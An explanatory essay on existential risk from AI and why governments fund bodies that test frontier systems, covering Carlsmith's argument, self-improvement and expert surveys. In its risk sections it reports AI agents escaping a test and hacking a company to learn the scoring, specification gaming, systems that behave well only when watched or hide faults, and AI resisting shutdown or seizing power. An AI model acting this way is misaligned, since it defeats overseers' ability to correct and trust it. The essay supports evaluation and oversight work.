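# Existential risk from AI as a reason for bodies that monitor and test frontier systems

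## Existential risk, frontier systems and the bodies that test them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its future. Researchers have written about the idea since the 1960s. Since 2023, the governments of the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries have set up laboratories to test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities. Non-profit and commercial evaluators, such as METR in California, do similar work, as do the developers that train the systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluation body is any organisation that tests or monitors these systems, other than the team that built them.

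### Existential and catastrophic risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (one person, a group or all of humankind) and intensity (whether those affected can recover). An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, meaning that the outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

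A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom considers a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan a risk of this kind, because it could destroy the cities it hit but would not permanently destroy humankind's potential. As an example of an existential risk, he imagined a superintelligent machine that someone asks to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

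Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on more than the number of deaths. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added the requirement that the harm affect all or almost all future generations, and he listed four classes of outcome. Humanity may go extinct. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It may reach maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. People stay alive in several of these cases, so a world in which AI systems permanently held all real power while humans lived on could count as an existential catastrophe, even without mass killing.

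Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why the distinction might matter. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the largest gap was between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Most people see the largest gap between peace and the first war. Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, some 10^16 lives lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation, or a hundred million.

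That sum assumes that the value of lives adds up and that future lives count as much as present ones, which Bostrom presented as a simplification. A reader who rejects the second assumption has no basis for the astronomical figures and would consider a war that kills 99% of people nearly as bad as one that kills everyone. The difference between catastrophic and existential risk then becomes mostly one of degree.

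The definition does not require the danger to be physically real. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still classed it as having been an existential risk, because people at the time had to decide with the knowledge they had. He later used the analogy of a cave that may or may not hold a hungry lion. It makes sense to stay out until someone has looked. Looking can change what is reasonable to do next, even though it doesn't change what is in the cave, and an evaluation body offers roughly this service. Whether AI resembles the cave depends on premises about what future systems will be able to do, what they will aim at and whether people could stop them.

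### How developers make a frontier system

A frontier system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models or agents at a given time. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, whereas older AI programs did one. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-5 was part of it in the summer of 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build such systems. The core of a system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength, or weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than programmers setting them by hand. When the network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error and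 adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better.

Developers first gather and clean a huge collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training shapes the base model for use. Methods include rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct, such as proofs or working code. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

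The finished model is only part of what the public uses. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that joins several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful material. An agent is a model with added software that gives it memory, a web browser and the ability to carry out a plan over many steps. It can act on a computer with little supervision.

How a developer releases a model determines how much control anyone has over it afterwards. Most leading developers keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so they can change or withdraw the model later. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Developers also use systems inside their own companies, sometimes well before release, and Bengio and colleagues noted that outsiders know especially little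 about this use.

No one can tell from an AI system's design what it will be able to do. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and what to reward, but the patterns that produce the system's abilities emerge as training adjusts the weights, and researchers still understand those patterns poorly. New abilities sometimes appear without warning. Abilities are also uneven in ways that engineers could not have predicted from the design. In July 2025, models reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

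A model's abilities also depend on its set-up. The same weights achieve more with better tools, or with more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Further training, which changes the weights, can raise performance again. A test therefore measures a model in one particular set-up, and a stronger set-up may bring out more. Bengio and colleagues warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Developers still act on such results. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

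### What an evaluation body does

An evaluation body first needs access to a model, which requires the developer's consent when the developer keeps the weights. The UK institute has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff test models before release. Its American counterpart also relies on voluntary agreements, according to its own web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the US Commerce Department. Testers need no such agreement for an open-weight model. The American centre assessed one, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026.

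The staff then run dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a system can do something that would enable severe harm. Some of these tests are sets of questions, for instance on how to handle a pathogen. In others, the testers give an agent a task. They might build a mock company network, tell the agent to break into it, and record each command. The record matters as much as the outcome because it can show serious mistakes that the outcome hides. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Older methods check only whether the booking is right, so they can miss a mistake the agent made on the way. Kapoor added that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

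Finally, the body reports its findings, and who receives them affects what the work can achieve. A report to the developer can lead to fixes. For example, the UK institute found serious weaknesses in one model that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. A report to ministers informs policy. A published report lets other researchers check the work, though attackers may also learn something from it.

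The Associated Press compared this with how the US government tests cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls with dummies inside, publishes what it learns and sets national standards. The American centre's job is to evaluate AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards. Countries differ in what the law allows each kind of body to demand or forbid.

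The centre's list of tasks also shows that its daily work is far removed from human extinction. NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Most of these harms are catastrophic in the sense given above. Testing for them is relevant to existential risk only with a further argument, for example that a system able to break into well-defended networks would also be hard to shut down.

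### From an essay to state laboratories

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, set out the core of the worry in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed every human at such tasks could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. He expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to surpass humans in this way would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

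For decades few people worked on that proviso. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his 2014 book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine much more capable than its makers might pursue a goal they had specified badly, and would have reason to resist correction, since it could not reach its goal if it were switched off.

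The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the argument to people outside academic philosophy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures are good evidence that people close to the technology took the danger seriously, but little evidence of its size, because the statement gave no probability and did not explain how extinction might come about. It also did not propose an institution to address the risk.

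Governments set up the institutions. The United Kingdom set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", and on 1 and 2 November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments present, including those of the United States and China, agreed in a declaration that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. They referred to catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction. The summit also led to the series of scientific reports that Bengio chairs.

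Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute during the summit. That week, following an executive order by President Biden, the United States founded an institute with the same name inside NIST. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not yet let the institutes test their most advanced models before release. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press, and less than a tenth of the cost of developing a single leading system.

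At another summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes began that November, and its members pledged in their *Mission Statement* to align their research, testing and guidance. The network has since run joint tests of agents. It has also published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

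### The names

Almost every one of these bodies has changed its name, and older documents use the older names.

| Body | Name at founding | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| US institute | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (October 2026) |
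| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

The British institute kept its initials, AISI, when it was renamed. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2026 the government abolished the science department that the institute was part of and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

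CAISSI is the third name of the American institute. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it was called CAISI "until recently". The tasks listed on the centre's current page also match, almost word for word, those that MeriTalk printed in June 2025 in *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The assessment of GLM-5.2 on that page still carries the CAISI label.

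The latest change came about because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He kept the existing legal definition of AI, as Space.com reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), so a "super intelligence" in an American government document from October 2026 onwards may be an ordinary chatbot. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

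The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now focus on the science of evaluation, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains. Critics read some of these changes as a sign of whose interests the bodies serve, but a name alone is not enough evidence to determine that.

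## Stating the existential-risk claim so that it can be checked

The statement that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies signed in 2023 did not explain how AI might cause extinction, and critics still complain that most warnings leave this out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. "AI could kill everyone" does not meet that standard, because hardly anything short of the event would settle it. The claim is easier to check when it is broken into a chain of narrower premises. Testers can already examine the premises about existing systems, while those about future companies, governments and technologies are forecasts that evidence can make more or less likely.

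### Routes to catastrophe

Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The usual scenario begins with a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those its developer intended. Such a system might behave well while people can still correct it, then use its access to computers, money or infrastructure to make correction impossible. This could happen without anyone wanting it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned of systems that can "acquire real power and resources", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In the same article, David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, stressed how much people willingly hand over to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. Handing over such decisions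 reduces how much power a system would have to seize.

Misuse requires a person with harmful intent, and the case that worries researchers most is an engineered pathogen. An attacker would need a design, the means to produce it and a way to spread it, and AI would have to supply whatever the attacker lacked. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that a design alone achieves little, because the sequence of steps, the temperature and the environment all have to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a much smarter system could overcome this by tricking a scientist into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run. Larsen's scenario is a case of loss of control rather than misuse, because the harmful aim is the system's own.

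A pathogen released in an attack would be an existential catastrophe only if it reached almost everyone, including people on remote islands and people who isolate themselves, or left survivors unable ever to rebuild. The attacker might still have an advantage over the defenders. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. That makes mass deaths more plausible but does not prove that extinction would follow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of risk that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, though only 26.8% did so, and the question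 did not concern extinction.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that human influence could erode as AI takes over people's work, without any single transformative advance in AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, companies and states have less reason to look after human interests, and people have less leverage over them. This process involves no attacker or AI that turns against people, and every step could be voluntary and profitable.

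*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This assumption may be wrong, because voters who are losing their incomes could force governments to slow the technology down, and a society whose institutions are failing could be unable to keep building it. The scenarios work only if people lose the power to object before they see enough reason to do so.

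In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from one sudden event that kills humanity or irreversibly curtails its potential. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, usually classed as social or ethical problems, until together they pass a critical threshold. Nobody knows where these thresholds lie. Loss of control is usually described as a decisive risk, while gradual disempowerment is an accumulative one. Tests of particular systems are relevant to decisive risks, because a decisive catastrophe depends largely on what those systems can do and what they try to do. An accumulative catastrophe depends on trends across a whole society, and a model that passes every test could still contribute to it.

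### Carlsmith's calculation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the loss-of-control argument premise by premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the probability of each premise coming true by 2070, assuming that the premises before it do. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. Carlsmith put less weight than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human work, and on scenarios where one actor comes to dominate the world.

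| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great damage | 65% | 14% |
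| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six figures are personal judgements, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The total leaves out deliberate misuse and gradual disempowerment, so it covers only one route to existential catastrophe.

Small disagreements about the premises produce large disagreements about the total. If a reader accepts four of the figures but doubles the two that stand at 40%, which concern the difficulty of alignment and the growth of power-seeking into full disempowerment, the total rises to about 21%. Lowering both to 10% instead gives 0.3%, so two people who agree on the other four premises can differ more than sixtyfold. Changing the first two premises matters much less, so people can agree that powerful AI is coming and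 still disagree widely about whether it will be fatal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. Someone far more confident than that, who puts both of the first two premises at 95%, gets a total of only 8.9%.

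Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, calls this way of calculating the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about an even chance and arrived at roughly 2%. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so the more stages an author lists, the smaller the product becomes. Six stages at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. A list of stages may also omit other paths to the same outcome.

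A subtler mistake is to judge each stage separately when the same facts bear on several of them. A reader might think AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If control is hard, each of the two 40% premises has a 70% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then averages 40%, as in Carlsmith's figures, but the chance that both are true is 25%, not the 16% found by multiplying the averages. This reader's total should therefore be 8% rather than 5.1%. Carlsmith correctly asked for each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, but this is hard to do in one's head.

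The objection also applies to arguments that the risk is high, since a pessimist could divide survival into stages (every leading developer solves alignment, nobody steals the weights, governments respond in time) and make it look improbable by the same arithmetic. A single overall guess avoids the problem but hides where people disagree. Carlsmith's breakdown is more useful for finding those disagreements than for estimating the overall probability.

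### Would capable systems seek power?

The premises about power-seeking rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, controls more resources and prevents others from changing its goal. A system may therefore pursue these things as means, whatever its developer built it to do. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for certain simplified decision problems, where the best strategy for most possible goals is to avoid shutdown and keep more options open.

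The proof covers ideal planners and counts across all possible goals, but trained neural networks are not ideal planners, and developers do not pick goals at random. Preferring to keep running is also very different from disempowering humanity. A system might care slightly about gaining resources and far more about following instructions, or it might judge that a bid for power would probably fail.

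*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence of specification gaming in real systems, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions while defeating their purpose. It found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. The closest case since then is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They gained forbidden access as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts, but a better test score is a much more limited goal than lasting power.

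The difficulty of alignment is harder to state precisely. Training rewards what developers can measure, which can differ from what they want. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The agent outscored human players without finishing the race by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. Good behaviour in training also doesn't establish what a system aims to do, because a system that aims to help and one that behaves well only when observed can produce identical records. Once a system's work is too advanced for human raters to judge, they no longer know which outputs to reward. Chan and colleagues write that using AI systems to oversee other AI systems reliably is an unsolved problem, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their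 work.

There are also reasons to think the problem is manageable. Customers do not want a system that cheats, so developers lose money if they don't fix it. Each generation of systems gives developers a chance to find failures before the stakes rise further. AI may also help with safety research. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did.

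The difficulty of alignment depends largely on whether faults stay visible as systems become more capable. If they do, developers can repair them one by one, and alignment need not be much harder than other engineering. But if training against visible faults mostly teaches a system to hide them, fewer faults will be recorded even as the danger grows. Someone who thinks this second possibility is likely has good reason to choose a figure much higher than Carlsmith's 40%.

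### Recursive self-improvement

Carlsmith's argument can succeed without recursive self-improvement. But fast enough self-improvement would make every premise about control more likely to be true, because developers would have less time to notice a fault in one generation before the next replaced it. Recursive self-improvement, the loop that I. J. Good described, does not require a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people and computers. Each round of improvement must add to the capacity for further improvement, so AI systems that merely help with research do not meet the definition.

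#### Thorstad's critique

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) is a detailed philosophical critique of the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. The claim requires improvement to accelerate for a sustained period, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have given too little support for such growth.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Another reason is bottlenecks, since a process can run no faster than its slowest step. Progress in AI has also taken enormous inputs. In games such as chess and Go, steady gains in playing strength have required exponential growth in computing power.

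Thorstad also examines the arguments of leading defenders of the hypothesis, including David Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this assumption, systems could keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit. Suppose a system is 10% better than its predecessor, but the successor it designs is only 5% better again, the next 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would level off at about 21% above the starting point.

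#### Replies from economics

Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, do not answer Thorstad by name, but they address most of these points. They accept that ideas become harder to find, and ask whether the research workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. Once AI systems do all the research, better software lets the same chips run more and better researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

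The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest model, the AI workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, and each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

- If r = 0.7, the factor is 1.23. Each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and progress fades.
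- If r = 1, the factor is 1 and progress continues at a constant rate.
- If r = 1.5, the factor is 0.71. Each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, and progress accelerates.

An intelligence explosion is therefore possible despite diminishing returns, provided that r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

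This is a real answer to the argument from diminishing returns, but it depends on sparse data and on full automation, which no company has achieved. Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks holds up better. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues concede that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though they do not know whether experiments must grow that way. They also have no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress, although a training run can take three months or more. They expect the supply of internet text for training models to be too small to sustain even the current pace after 2028, but AI research may escape the shortage because agents can quickly test whether a change works.

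#### The evidence from 2026

AI systems did 1% of Anthropic's research and development on their own in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. By May, AI systems were writing over 80% of the code the company approved. Anthropic rated the share of research and development itself, with the help of its own models. That share also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining 74% probably includes the hardest tasks to automate. GPT-6, for instance, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

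In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop can already sustain itself. They traced each feedback loop as a series of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% better AI raises research output by 0.5%, and 1% more research output makes AI 1.2% better. An initial 1% gain then returns as only 0.6% (0.5 × 1.2), so it dies away. Self-sustaining acceleration needs stronger loops. The economists roughly estimated from existing data that today's loops still fall short, although the loops seem to be getting stronger. They also warned that AI could improve at benchmarks for AI research without improving as much at broader work.

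The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are approaching it. Clark goes further in his own newsletter. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he put the chance at over 60% that AI research with no human involvement will be possible by the end of 2028, and called this a reluctant view. No published evidence yet demonstrates a sustained loop of AI improving AI.

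Even researchers do not use the term "recursive self-improvement" in the same way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 26.2% said that recursive self-improvement already existed and 35% expected it to take between 3 and 25 years. Some respondents may have had research assistance in mind, and others a process that runs with hardly any human work. In the survey, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% did not find it plausible at all.

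### What experts believe

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 5%. The group ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that the 1,489 answers to the extinction question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

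The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania describes a survey from the same month with the same median, in which a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Some critics think such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy.

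The medians are easy to overinterpret. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied to the latest survey, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others. Wording also affects the result. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a different group of 661 researchers how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice that for the broader question, although an outcome cannot be more likely by one path than by all paths together. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that questions framed in this way promote the idea of an existential threat. The survey's leader defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and blamed much of the criticism on misunderstandings.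 The surveys show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a fringe of the field, but they are a poor guide to whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

Individual researchers at the leading companies have given higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and developers do not coordinate a slowdown. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists these estimates and the differences in their assumptions. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's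 human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

These people know the systems well, but they are not a random sample. Irving was one of twelve current and former employees interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admitted that its sample was unrepresentative and over-represented safety teams. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory pays her, Smartmania reported.

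Forecasters with a record of accuracy have been far less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and conflicts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, a much stricter test than the "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but hardly changed each other's minds.

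It isn't obvious which group is more likely to be right. AI experts may have entered the field because they were worried about AI, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that score in July 2025. The experts came closer, but one question is weak evidence of which group is better at judging the risk of extinction.

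*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the median of the latest human survey, but it is hardly an independent opinion, because models learn from text in which people debate this subject.

### Which premises a test could bear on

The easiest of Carlsmith's premises to test is that AI systems can outperform people at tasks that bring power. A dangerous-capability evaluation can show whether a system breaks into a defended network or plans a long project without help. A success proves that the ability exists, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the system might have succeeded with a stronger set-up. A failure also does not show what a system trained next year will be able to do.

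Tests can also reveal misaligned behaviour. If an agent disables its own monitoring in a simulated company, testers have found a fault, whatever the explanation. But no number of clean results can show that a system would behave well in every situation it will meet, especially if it can tell when it is being tested. Testers could compare successive generations of systems to see whether faults become rarer with training and whether the remaining ones become harder to find. Such a trend would be direct evidence on the difficulty of alignment, a premise whose estimated probability strongly affects Carlsmith's total.

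The step from harmful power-seeking to permanent disempowerment can be only partly tested. Evaluators can measure some of what a system would need, such as being able to copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown. The outcome would also depend on network defences, how quickly people noticed and whether governments cooperated, none of which is a property of the model. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with harmless laboratory work that resembles weapons work, but they cannot release a pathogen to see how far it spreads.

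Other premises cannot be tested in a laboratory. The evidence on incentives to build comes from investment and company plans. Statistics on employment, income and the delegation of decisions would be better evidence about gradual disempowerment than an evaluation of any single model. Whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on what matters in humanity's future, which no experiment can determine.

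The most useful evidence about recursive self-improvement is in company records. To estimate r, researchers need to know how developers divide their spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues listed measurements that companies could feasibly publish. Some companies voluntarily publish a few such measurements, but Chan and colleagues found that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover developers' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what developers must report.

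## Deciding whether the risk calls for an outside body

Even if Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is right, a government would need a reason to set up an institution rather than rely on the developers, who know their systems best and would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. The usual case for a safety regulator is that something stops companies from taking enough care on their own. Frontier AI developers would bear only part of the harm they might cause, and they lose ground to rivals if they are cautious. They also know far more about their systems than anyone who might hold them to account, and they could not learn from a failure that nobody can undo. Outside testing helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

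### Who bears the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision behind it. Shareholders in an AI company can lose no more than they invested, so any harm beyond the company's value falls on others. Suppose an extra month of safety work costs a developer £100 million and lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would cost the world £10 trillion, that month is worth £1 billion to the public. If the company is worth £500 billion, the month is worth only £50 million to its owners, who would save money by skipping it.

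Extinction would kill the owners of AI companies too, so they have a personal reason to be careful, but it is weaker than the public's. A chief executive who thinks only of family and friends ignores about eight billion other people, and may expect enormous wealth if the gamble succeeds.

Testing alone does not change who bears the losses from a catastrophe. It can document a danger, so that insurers charge for it and the developer cannot later claim in court that it did not know. That might deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that people would survive, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. To correct the incentive, a government would have to make the developer pay before any harm happens, or give a public authority the power to stop a release.

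### What outsiders can learn

A developer can see its own training records, unreleased models and unpublished failures. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that nothing can replace a developer's own tests, because its staff understand the design and have deeper access than outsiders. They also wanted evidence from outside researchers, who would explore the model themselves, and from independent auditors, who would judge whether it was safe to train or release.

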